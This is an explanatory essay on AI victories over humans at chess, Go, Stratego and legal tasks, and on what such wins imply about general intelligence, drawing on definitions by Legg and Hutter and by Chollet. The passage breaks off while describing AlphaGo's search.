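# AI victories over humans in law and strategy games, and what they show about general intelligence

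## The contests, the systems and the terms

Computer programs have beaten leading human players at one strategy game after another since the 1990s, and software has outscored lawyers at several kinds of legal work since the early 2000s. In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. In March 2016 in Seoul, the AI company DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, a professional Go player with 18 international titles. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2026) recalls that experts had thought play at that level was at least ten years away.

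Ten years later, the opponents were law professors. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026), sixteen professors from schools across the United States wrote and answered questions of the kind that students ask in a contracts course. They then compared pairs of answers without knowing which came from a colleague and which from a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and follows written instructions in many fields. The professors preferred the model's answer about 75 percent of the time.

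People usually ask what wins like these show beyond the task itself because they want to know how close machines are to general intelligence. General intelligence is roughly the ability to perform, or quickly learn, a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, though the exact definition is disputed. Headlines make the question harder to answer because they use "AI" for machines that have little in common.

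### Three kinds of machine

AlphaGo is a game engine, a program that chooses moves in a game with fixed rules. So was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Both relied on search, working through possible future moves before choosing one, and both needed a way to judge the resulting positions. Deep Blue used a scoring formula built from features that people had picked out, such as the number and importance of the pieces on each side. Its engineers tuned the formula's weights on a database of master games, and Deep Blue contained no neural networks. AlphaGo and most of the prominent engines since judge positions with neural networks that improve through self-play, playing against copies of themselves. Game engines have won matches in which the rules of the game determine the winner.

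Specialised legal software sorts or scores one type of document or claim. LawGeex, a legal technology company, built a program to find risky clauses in non-disclosure agreements. Feldman (2018), in *AI Proves to Be the Best Legal Mind for Contract Reviews*, reports that the company trained it on thousands of such agreements before testing it against lawyers. CaseCrunch, a startup founded by Cambridge law students, built a program that predicted whether Britain's Financial Ombudsman would uphold a customer's complaint about mis-sold payment protection insurance. In an older example, *The supreme court forecasting project*, Ruger, Kim and colleagues used ordinary statistics to forecast the US Supreme Court's decisions for its 2002 term from general characteristics of each case. Their model did better than a panel of legal specialists. Programs like these have won contests in which people and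 machine get the same sort of items and their answers are scored against an answer key.

The law professors' study tested another type of system. According to the ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*, the machines were Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model from Google, and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents a user supplies. Google did not build Gemini specifically to teach contracts, and the model can also write code or summarise a medical article. Contract questions often have no single right answer, so expert graders judged the winner, which is a different sort of measurement from checkmate.

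Game engines and specialised legal software are narrow systems, which means they were built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. Language models are not narrow in this sense, but that doesn't settle whether they are generally intelligent. Developers also reuse techniques across the three kinds of system. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) writes that the latest Gemini models use some of the techniques that his company, DeepMind, pioneered with AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero.

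### How a game engine chooses a move

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position and a Go player about 250, by Plaat's figures. Looking four turns ahead, two for each side, therefore means considering about 1.5 million lines of play in chess and about 3.9 billion in Go. To search so many lines, Deep Blue evaluated 200 million chess positions per second. Chess positions are also fairly easy to score roughly, since the side with more material is usually ahead. Nobody found a comparable rule for Go that a program could compute quickly, and Go programs designed like chess programs stayed at amateur level.

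*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo used neural networks to address both parts of the difficulty. A policy network takes in a position and proposes moves with a probability for each, so that the search can concentrate on the few worth examining. A value network estimates who is winning from a given position, so that the search can stop partway and use that estimate. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, merged the two into one network that outputs a list of move probabilities, p, and a number, v, that estimates the result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

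AlphaZero searched far more selectively than Stockfish, a leading conventional chess engine. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero won their match while examining 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

Self-play is how the network gets good enough to guide the search. AlphaZero's network starts with random parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, written θ), so its first games are close to random too. It plays both sides. At each turn the program runs a search guided by the current network, and the search produces its own set of move probabilities, π, based on how often it visited each move. When the game ends, the rules supply the actual result, z. Training then adjusts the parameters to make this quantity smaller:

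(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

(z − v)² is large when the network's predicted result is far from the actual one. −π·log p is large when the network assigned low probability to the moves the search ranked highest, and c‖θ‖² penalizes large parameter values. The search usually picks better moves than the network's initial output because it looks ahead. Training the network to match those moves improves it, which in turn improves the next search, and the cycle repeats over millions of games. AlphaZero learned this way from the rules alone, without human games. AlphaGo was first trained to imitate human experts and then trained through self-play.

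### Hidden information

Chess and Go players see the whole board. In poker each player holds cards that the others cannot see, and in Stratego, a board game resembling military chess, each player arranges 40 pieces whose identities stay concealed from the opponent until they meet in battle. This is hidden information: facts that one player knows and another does not. (Dice are a different thing. Backgammon players cannot predict the next roll, but neither of them knows anything that the other doesn't.)

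Hidden information changes what makes a move good. In chess, a move's value depends on the position it leads to, but in poker, the value of a large bet on a strong hand depends partly on how often the player would make the same bet with a weak one. If the player never bluffs, opponents will fold. A program therefore has to decide how often to take each action with every hand it could hold, not just the one it has.

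The amount of hidden information varies enormously from game to game. In Texas hold'em, a player may hold any of 1,326 two-card hands, and the most successful older methods needed more computation as that number rose. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces. Their program, Ataraxos, adds another network that guesses the opponent's concealed pieces. The program draws many plausible guesses, plays out candidate moves under each one, and uses the outcomes to refine its choice.

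### A trained system and the method that trained it

DeepMind presented AlphaZero as a single algorithm that had mastered chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver and colleagues used the same method for all three games but trained a separate copy of the program for each. The copies shared a network design and settings, apart from the amount of random noise that makes the program try unusual moves, but each ended up with its own parameters, fitted to its game. The chess copy takes in a chess position and returns probabilities for chess moves, so it cannot take a Go position as input.

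The name "Ataraxos" also covers several programs. Sokota and colleagues used it for programs that play Stratego, Barrage Stratego (a variant with eight pieces a side), the cooperative card game Hanabi and the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*. The programs share a design but were trained separately. The claim that Ataraxos plays four games can therefore be true of the method even though no single trained system plays more than one. With a general-purpose language model, the same trained system attempts both the contracts question and the coding problem.

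### Elo ratings

Strong engines now mostly play other engines, and developers track their strength with Elo ratings, a scale first designed for chess players. The difference between two ratings gives the expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

When the ratings are equal, d is 0 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. When the stronger player leads by 400 points, 10^(−400/400) is 0.1, so that player's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91 points per game. The official table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), gives 0.92 for the same lead because it uses a slightly different curve.

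An expected score does not separate wins from draws, which can make a one-sided result look modest. In 100 games of chess, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 28 times, drew 72 and lost none. That is 64 points out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo. Ratings are also comparable only among players who have competed, directly or through others, in the same pool. Plaat gives 2814 for the checkers program Chinook in the mid-1990s and 4858 for a later version of AlphaGo, but the difference between those ratings is meaningless.

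### Human baselines

Every claim that a machine beat people depends on the human baseline, meaning which people it played and how they worked. The baseline for the Stratego program Ataraxos was demanding. Its opponent, Pim Niemeijer, was a four-time world champion who had spent more weeks at number one than any other player. Sokota and colleagues spread 20 games over three weeks so that he could rest and prepare. They told him that the program would not adapt to his play, so he could look for a weakness and keep exploiting it. They paid him $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

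CaseCrunch's opponents were lawyers who had signed up for a week-long challenge. They worked unsupervised and could look up whatever they liked, according to Legal IT Insider's *‘Machine beats man’ in CaseCrunch lawyer challenge*. They were not specialists in payment protection insurance, a limitation the ABA Journal included in its headline, *Artificial intelligence software outperforms lawyers (without subject matter expertise) in matchup*. CaseCrunch's scientific director, Ludwig Bull, said the team had struggled to find a subject that most lawyers could pick up quickly, because lawyers specialise so much.

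It also matters whether the comparison is with the average person or the best one. LawGeex tested its program against 20 experienced lawyers on five non-disclosure agreements. According to the World Economic Forum's *This AI outperformed 20 corporate lawyers at legal work* (2018), the program scored 94 percent, which beat the lawyers' average of 85 and tied the top scorer. The lowest-scoring lawyer got 67. News reports called these figures "accuracy", but they are F-measures, as the legal technology site Prism Legal explains. An F-measure combines the share of real issues found with the share of flagged issues that are real. In the law professors' study, the language models also performed about as well as the best instructor.

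### The main contests by date

| Year | Task | System | Opponent | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Checkers | Chinook | Human challenger for its man–machine title | 1 win, 31 draws | Plaat |
| 1997 | Chess | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov, world champion | 3½–2½ | Plaat |
| 1997 | Othello | Logistello | Takeshi Murakami, world champion | 6–0 | Plaat |
| 2002–03 | Forecasting US Supreme Court decisions | Statistical model | Legal specialists | Model did better | Ruger and colleagues |
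| 2016 | Go | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | 4–1 | Plaat |
| 2017 | Poker, two players | Libratus | Top professionals | Libratus won | Plaat |
| 2017 | Predicting rulings on insurance complaints | CaseCrunch | Lawyers, not specialists in the subject | 86.6% v 62.3% correct | University of Cambridge (2017) |
| 2018 | Finding risks in non-disclosure agreements | LawGeex | 20 experienced lawyers | 94% v average of 85% (F-measure) | World Economic Forum |
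| 2018 | StarCraft, a real-time war game | AlphaStar | Leading human players | AlphaStar won its test matches | Plaat |
| 2019 | Poker, six players | Pluribus | Top professionals | Pluribus won | Plaat |
| 2025 | Stratego | Ataraxos | Pim Niemeijer, four-time world champion | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws | Sokota and colleagues |
| 2026 | Answering contracts students' questions | Language models | 16 US law professors | Graders preferred the models about 75% of the time | Nyarko and colleagues |

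## Arguments about what a win implies

### Why people expected a chess champion to be generally intelligent

Before any computer played chess well, some founders of AI research expected that building a champion would mean solving much of the problem of intelligence. In a 1958 paper on chess programs, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon called chess "the intellectual game par excellence" and wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Simon was still using the line in 1973, according to Ensmenger's (2011) history of computer chess, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*

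The expectation rested on how people play. Newell pointed out in 1973 that human players plan, evaluate, search, recognise patterns and learn from books and their own games. Chollet quotes this passage in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) and identifies the hidden assumption that a machine would need the same abilities to play as well as people do.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat every human player. He thought a program that good would have "general intelligence", and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

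Deep Blue refuted Douglas Hofstadter's prediction in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that only a generally intelligent program could beat every human at chess. The computer scientist Ernest Davis reread the book after Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue in 1996. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis observed that the program could not explain what checkmate was or answer whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. It could only produce an excellent next move. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the moves and working out where the program was weak. An improved Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

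"I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," Hofstadter told the New York Times in 1996, in an article The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He said a machine could bypass deep thinking, the way you can fly without flapping your wings. The computer scientist Drew McDermott used the same comparison to argue the opposite in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997). He wrote that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because its wings don't flap.

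McDermott agreed that Deep Blue was unintelligent, but his reason was that it was too narrow to pick up a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. He rejected the more popular complaint that it only searched "blindly". He argued that each neuron in a grandmaster's brain is just as blind, and that if grandmasters unconsciously compare a position with 10,000 they have studied, a computer doing the same would look as mechanical as Deep Blue.

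Simon went further and told the Times that Deep Blue was thinking. The philosopher John Searle compared the machine to a pocket calculator and said that human intelligence requires consciousness, an objection that no match result could settle. McDermott's objection, which can be checked by looking at what else the machine can do, is the one that matters for general intelligence.

### Racing fruit flies

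John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", objected to how the field reached champion-level chess. Since the 1960s researchers had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly, a simple organism that geneticists use to study heredity. In an unfinished paper, McCarthy (1989) already held that chess programming had turned into a sport and a business. A month after Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies to race. He said this would have produced some science, but mostly very fast flies.

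McCarthy listed what chess programmers had given up. Human players consider only a few promising moves. Early programs did too, but they sometimes discarded good moves, and around 1969 programmers found that a fast computer did better by examining every move. One early Soviet program ruled out moves that resembled a move already refuted in a similar position. Later programmers dropped that idea, so their programs rejected the same moves millions of times. People also divide the board into regions and analyse them somewhat separately. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32, where people would play almost as well as on a normal board but the programs of his day would be unable to search deeply.

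If McCarthy was right, competition makes wins less informative. Programmers under pressure to win keep whatever works on the standard board, which may be what is least useful elsewhere. He wanted tournaments with severe limits on computation, such as one second per move on the same type of machine, so that better ideas would decide the result. Ensmenger similarly concludes from the field's history that computer chess produced little fundamental theory. Kasparov disagrees, and argued after AlphaZero appeared that chess still serves as a laboratory of cognition.

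McCarthy's forecast about Go was half right. He wrote that a strong Go program would have to select among moves, which AlphaGo's policy network does. He also thought it "absolutely necessary" for a program to partition the board into regions, but AlphaGo won without a separate component for that.

### Legg and Hutter: reward in every computable environment

Nearly everyone in the Deep Blue debate agreed that the machine was narrow. Comparing it with AlphaZero or a language model requires a more precise definition of generality. Two definitions have been especially influential, and they differ on what to credit in a capable but heavily trained machine.

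Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with informal definitions by psychologists and other experts and condensed them into one idea: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this mathematical, they describe any task as an exchange. An agent takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. In their simplest example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The way the coins land is the observation, and a correct guess earns the reward. A game of chess fits the same scheme if the reward comes for winning. Their measure is

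Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The agent π is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in the environment μ. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Υ is the agent's universal intelligence.

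The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit needed to describe μ. Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because E is infinite. They chose these weights to favour agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, which Legg and Hutter take as a sign that people consider it intelligent to use the razor.

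Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence adds up an agent's expected reward across many environments, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Deep Blue's expected reward is very high in chess, but chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward elsewhere. If, to use invented numbers, describing chess took 500 bits and describing a simple guessing game took 20, the guessing game would count 2⁴⁸⁰ times as much as chess, a factor with 145 digits. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue ranks below a crude learner, though that learner would be hopeless at chess. It keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations, picks the action with the best record 90 percent of the time and otherwise acts at random.

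A copy of AlphaZero trained on chess is no more general, since it too can only play chess. If the agent is taken to be AlphaZero's whole training procedure, it is somewhat more general, because the procedure can learn more than one game. But its search relies on rules that programmers supply, so it cannot start in an environment whose rules it must discover.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that Occam's razor cannot justify the weights. Legg and Hutter themselves raise the possibility that people may not score far above some existing learning algorithms, because much of the human brain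 is specialised for information from human senses. If so, a high Υ could have little to do with being able to do most of what people do.

### Chollet: how efficiently a system acquires skill

Chollet, a researcher at Google when he wrote his paper, thinks that a single absolute scale for all minds is a mistake. He argues that human intelligence is itself specialised, and that a useful measure needs a stated scope, which for practical purposes means tasks that matter to people. He also thinks that adding up a system's performance across tasks measures the wrong thing. Developers can raise a system's skill at a task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data, and neither makes the system better at coping with something new.

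His extreme case is a program that stores an enormous table of situations, each with a good response, and handles a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. Given unlimited data, the program could master any video game while having almost no ability to generalise.

So Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that involve some novelty. For one task and one course of training, the core of the formula is the ratio

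GD / (P + X)

P stands for priors, the share of a successful program for the task that the system already has at the start. X stands for experience, the relevant new information that the system receives in training, measured against the length of the same program. Chollet writes E for experience, but X avoids a clash with Legg and Hutter's E. X is higher for a system that needs to see the same thing many times, and it can rise above 1. GD is the generalisation difficulty, which measures how much of the successful program is still missing given the starting system and the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly. If the test only repeats the training, GD is 0.

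The full measure, in the version where the system has to reach a fixed level of skill, is

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + X)]

Here θ is the required skill level and ω is the value people place on reaching it. C is a course of training that gets the system to that level, p(C) is the probability of that course, and the sum runs over all such courses.

In a made-up example, two learners reach the same skill on a task with a GD of 0.5, and each starts with a P of 0.1. The first needs an X of 0.4 and scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4), or 1. The second needs six times as much experience, an X of 2.4, and scores 0.5/(0.1 + 2.4), or 0.2. A third system performs just as well but has nearly everything built in, so its P is 0.98, its X is 0 and its GD cannot be more than about 0.02. It scores about 0.02.

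Deep Blue resembles the third system because its engineers wrote the search and the scoring formula beforehand. Chollet calls a trained network like AlphaZero's a "skill program", the fixed output of a learning process, and reserves the word "intelligent" for the process. A score would therefore apply to DeepMind's training procedure, not to the trained network.

Taken literally, the formula gives that procedure a low score for chess too, because it counts information and ignores computing time. A short program that contained the rules and followed every line to the end would play perfect chess if it could run for long enough. Once a system contains the rules, it needs hardly any more information about chess, so P is high and GD is low. Chess is hard because of the computation it requires. Chollet says that one could add computational efficiency to the definition, but he leaves it out of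 the main version.

He does not present this as the one true definition of intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker accepts efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) questions more broadly whether intelligence benchmarks measure anything stable. It proposes generality instead, meaning good performance across a broad range of tasks. Other researchers have tried to define general AI through batteries of tests.

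Both definitions give a chess engine a low score. They would diverge over a system that performs well in a great many environments after training on an enormous amount of data, because Legg and Hutter's sum counts performance regardless of how the system achieved it, while Chollet's formula divides by experience. A general-purpose language model is much closer to that case than any game engine, which is one reason people who agree about Deep Blue can disagree about language models.

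### How far a win should change a belief

Bayes' rule makes the disagreement over Deep Blue easier to see. Suppose an observer knows nothing about how a machine works and gives it a 5 percent chance of being general. A general system would win the contest with probability 0.9, and a narrow one with probability q. After a win, the probability that the machine is general becomes

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × q)

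Everything depends on q.

| Chance that a narrow system wins (q) | Probability that the winner is general |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 49% |
| 0.2 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 8.7% |
| 0.8 | 5.6% |

If narrow systems win only one time in twenty, a win raises an observer's estimate that the system is generally intelligent from 5 percent to nearly even odds, but if they win four times in five, the estimate barely changes. The founders of AI who expected so much from chess in effect believed that a narrow system had almost no chance of winning.

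Observers seldom know q beforehand. Suppose one thinks the task is equally likely to be hard to win by narrow means, with q at 0.05, or easy, with q at 0.8. A win then raises the probability that the machine is general from 5 percent to only about 10 percent, and the probability that the task was easy from 50 percent to about 90 percent. This observer learns much more about the task than about the machine. Hofstadter drew that kind of conclusion in 1996 when he decided that chess did not require thought.

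People tend to judge how much a win shows about general intelligence by how hard the game is for people, which is a poor guide. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) notes that DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the "most challenging of domains" and asks for whom it is challenging. Mathematics and chess have proved easier to automate than making sense of a visual scene. Mitchell cites the psychologist Gary Marcus, who offered charades as a game that is easy for people but much harder than Go for a machine.

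Chollet explains why skill at a game is good evidence of general intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it at a high level must have used a general ability to learn. It is a mistake to assume the same of machines, which can reach that skill in other ways.

The calculation is less necessary when observers can examine how the machine works. Observers knew, for example, that Deep Blue could only play chess. The calculation is more useful when a system's range of abilities is uncertain, or when the question is whether a method, such as the one that won at Go, would work on other problems.

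### The first-step fallacy

Most people who saw Deep Blue as a milestone thought it was a step towards a machine with general intelligence, not that it was one already. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had attacked this reasoning in the 1960s, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus adopted his name for it, the first-step fallacy. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) argues that early success does not justify predicting eventual success, because a serious obstacle may lie ahead. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared such reasoning to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

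Mitchell describes four fallacies in thinking about AI, the first of which is that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. She quotes descriptions of Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, of IBM's Watson as a first step into "cognitive systems", and of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a step towards general intelligence. Like Dreyfus, she expects common sense to be the obstacle that people who hold this view did not foresee.

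The argument shows that a win is not sufficient evidence of progress, but it does not show that any particular win was a dead end. The monkey comparison is persuasive because everyone knows that climbing trees contributes nothing to rocketry, but nobody knew in advance which AI techniques would carry over. Of Mitchell's own examples, Deep Blue's methods led mainly to better game programs, while language models built on the same general lines as GPT-3 now answer contracts questions and write code. It was therefore fair to call GPT-3 a "step", at least if that means a step towards a wider range of abilities.

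Dreyfus also made a stronger claim, that there was no reason to think AI was making progress or was even possible. That doesn't follow from the fallacy, because showing that one piece of evidence is weak doesn't rule out better evidence.

### Built-in knowledge

AlphaZero trained without human games, which seemed to answer the objection that its intelligence came from its engineers. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Marcus replied that much was still built in. For example, people designed the tree search rather than having the program learn it from data. On this view, AlphaZero is a hybrid of learning and engineering, and its success is poor evidence that learning alone can produce intelligence.

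Game-playing systems do rely on built-in machinery, but this need not count against their generality. Chollet argues that people can learn so much from so little because they have innate assumptions about objects, numbers, space and other agents. How widely the built-in part applies matters more. Deep Blue's scoring formula was useful only for chess, while AlphaZero's search procedure works for many board games if someone supplies the rules. A win by AlphaZero therefore depends less on built-in knowledge of one game than a win by Deep Blue did.

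A game-playing program's skill owes much more to experience than a human player's does. Chollet's example is OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, which trained on 45,000 years of play and could still use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. In 2019 he knew of no use for AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games. Hassabis later said that Gemini uses some of their techniques, but this does not contradict Chollet, because Hassabis was referring to the methods and not the trained programs.

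### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone knows or is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who stumbles over a sentence still knows the grammar. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that researchers who compare people with machines should draw the same distinction. A machine may have an ability but fail to show it because of a superficial limit of the test or of its inputs. Firestone recommended putting people and machines under similar constraints before concluding that one of them lacks an ability.

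A system can also play well with little understanding of the game. Deep Blue's moves looked like those of a player who understood chess, but Davis's question about the bishop shows how little it understood. His method of asking the winner something that any human of that standard could answer easily is a good one in general.

Everyday language makes it easy to forget to check what else a program can do. Mitchell quotes David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, saying that AlphaGo "thought it would win" only late in one game. Silver knew that the value network had produced a number, but a reader may credit the program with a concept of winning, and with whatever else a person who has that concept could do.

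McDermott's point about blind processes limits this objection. If a machine could answer Davis's questions, play on an altered board and explain its moves, it would be hard to keep denying its competence because its computations were mechanical. Further tests can reveal this kind of competence, so a critic who appeals to it should be able to name them.

### Moving the goalposts

Defenders of AI research have long complained that critics discount its successes, a complaint known as the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics would say that it wasn't thinking. Claude Shannon anticipated this in 1950, in the first published article on programming a computer to play chess. As Ensmenger quotes him, success would force people either to admit the possibility of mechanised thinking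 or "to further restrict our concept" of it.

Commentators proposed new tests for AI around the time of the Deep Blue matches. In 1996 the forecaster Paul Saffo asked in the Times article what the "new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go, or filling in a tax form without being audited. Two years later the logician Selmer Bringsjord argued that chess was too easy and proposed writing fiction as a test, in an essay summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*.

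Chollet replies that critics who reacted this way were usually right, even if they explained themselves badly. If intelligence lies in acquiring skills, then skill at any single fixed task cannot demonstrate it. Deep Blue's victory showed the intelligence of the engineers who worked out how to build it. He says the complaint against these critics confuses the engineers' problem-solving with the machine it produced.

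This is a good defence of giving up chess as a test, and the calculation with q supports it. Someone who learns how a narrow program won has reason to expect less from the next win of that kind. But a critic can abuse this defence by deciding after every success that the task never required intelligence, so that no result could count against the critic's view. Critics can avoid this by stating in advance which result would persuade them and which shortcuts would disqualify it. Chollet tried to do so with his own benchmark, ARC, a set of grid puzzles that test-takers and their developers are not supposed to have seen.

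Hofstadter revised his standard for machine intelligence and then kept to it. In 1996 he put music, poetry and literature above chess and said it would be terrible if a computer produced them at an artistic level. In a 2023 interview, transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he listed what computers "shouldn't be able to do" and had done: beat Kasparov, beat top Go players, translate, answer difficult questions, even write poetry. He said that his core beliefs were collapsing and that machines might very soon be more intelligent than people. Chess had not changed his view of machines in 1996, but by 2023 it was one of a series of successes in very different fields. The whole series is harder to explain purely by narrow abilities than any single success.

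### "Reward is Enough"

*Reward is Enough* (2021), by Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, makes the most ambitious case for connecting game-playing to general intelligence. It proposes that maximising reward in a rich environment is sufficient to produce the abilities people associate with intelligence, including perception, language, social skill and generalisation. To feed itself, for example, a squirrel needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with rivals. On this hypothesis, pursuing the single goal of getting food is enough to produce all of those abilities, so nobody has to design each one separately.

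AlphaZero fits the idea on a small scale. DeepMind rewarded it only for the result of the game, and it learned to play strong openings and well-timed sacrifices that nobody had programmed. If the hypothesis is right, a win at Go is evidence for a training method that would produce much broader abilities in a richer world. Legg and Hutter also describe an agent collecting reward from an environment, but they use reward to measure intelligence, while Silver and his co-authors argue that pursuing reward is enough to produce it.

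Critics have disputed the claim that maximizing reward is enough to produce general intelligence. Peter Vamplew and colleagues objected in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that a single number cannot adequately represent conflicting goals, such as speed and safety. Another difficulty is that Silver and his co-authors gave no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. Even if their method were sufficient in principle, it might be useless in practice because it could take a billion years of trial and error.

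Chollet's argument about shortcuts, published two years earlier, bears more directly on the hypothesis that maximising reward produces general abilities. A system optimised for one measure will take any route that satisfies it, and chess can be won without most of the abilities people use to play it. Maximising reward would produce general abilities only in an environment where the reward can't be earned without them. Silver and his co-authors can accept this, since they specify rich environments, but it weakens the support their hypothesis gets from games. Go has fixed rules, a visible board and an unlimited supply of practice games, so a player can earn all the available reward without learning to do anything but play Go.

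## Matches at chess and Go

A match at chess or Go has a clear winner, so nobody has to judge the quality of the play. The organisers still decide how long each side may think, what each may learn about the other beforehand, and whether one of them starts with an advantage, and these choices can change the score.

### Deep Blue against Kasparov

Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in Philadelphia in February 1996. He played an improved version over six games in New York in May 1997, with two hours for each side's first 40 moves. Kasparov won the first game and Deep Blue the second. They drew the next three, and Deep Blue won the last in 19 moves to win the match 3½–2½.

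Deep Blue listed its legal moves, the replies to each, the replies to those and so on, and scored the positions where it stopped looking. It then worked backwards from those scores to choose its move, assuming that each player would always take the line that scored best for that player. The method was decades old, and much of what IBM added was speed. IBM linked 30 computers to 480 chips it had designed only for chess. The computers searched the first few moves of each line and passed the resulting positions to the chips, which searched a little further and calculated the scores.

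Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built the machine, reported in 2002 that it had averaged 126 million positions per second in its longer searches during the match. In three minutes it could typically search every line about 12 moves deep, six for each side. It followed checks, captures and other forcing moves much further.

Deep Blue's chips could recognise about 8,000 features of a position, such as a rook with no pawns blocking its path. The engineers set most of the features' values by hand and adjusted some using their database of master games. Grandmasters helped to prepare Deep Blue's opening moves. In the final game, Kasparov played a risky defence that allows White to sacrifice a knight. Deep Blue played the sacrifice from these prepared moves, so human chess knowledge contributed much to that win.

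Kasparov complained about the conditions. IBM's team could study games from his whole career, but he had no recent games by the machine to study. The rules also let the team change the program between games. In the second game Deep Blue made a quiet move when it had a chance to win pawns, and Kasparov thought this looked like a human grandmaster's choice. He asked for the machine's logs of its calculations. IBM refused during the match and published them later, and nobody has shown from them that a person intervened. Kasparov wanted another match, but IBM retired the machine. In his 2017 book *Deep Thinking* he judged the IBM team more kindly and his own play more harshly.

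The missing games and the changes between rounds are relevant to whether Deep Blue was really the better player in 1997. They matter less to the broader question of whether computers can beat humans at chess, because chess programs on ordinary computers later became much stronger than any human.

### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo started by imitating people. According to DeepMind's 2016 paper, the team trained a policy network on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server to predict the human player's next move. Its predictions were correct 57 percent of the time. Copies of the network then played each other, and training made the winners' moves more likely. The improved network beat the original in more than 80 percent of their games.

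The team next had the improved network play 30 million games against itself. They took one position from each game, labelled it with the eventual winner, and trained the value network on these positions. They used only one per game because successive positions are nearly identical and share the same result. A network trained on whole games had memorised outcomes and evaluated new positions poorly.

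During a game, AlphaGo built a tree of possible continuations, using the policy network to guide which branches it explored. To judge a new position, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout, in which a simple, very fast program finished the game for both sides. It then played the move that the search had visited most often. The search used the policy network that imitated people, so AlphaGo still drew on human knowledge during play. DeepMind found that this network worked better in the search than the stronger one from self-play, perhaps because people consider a more varied set of good moves.

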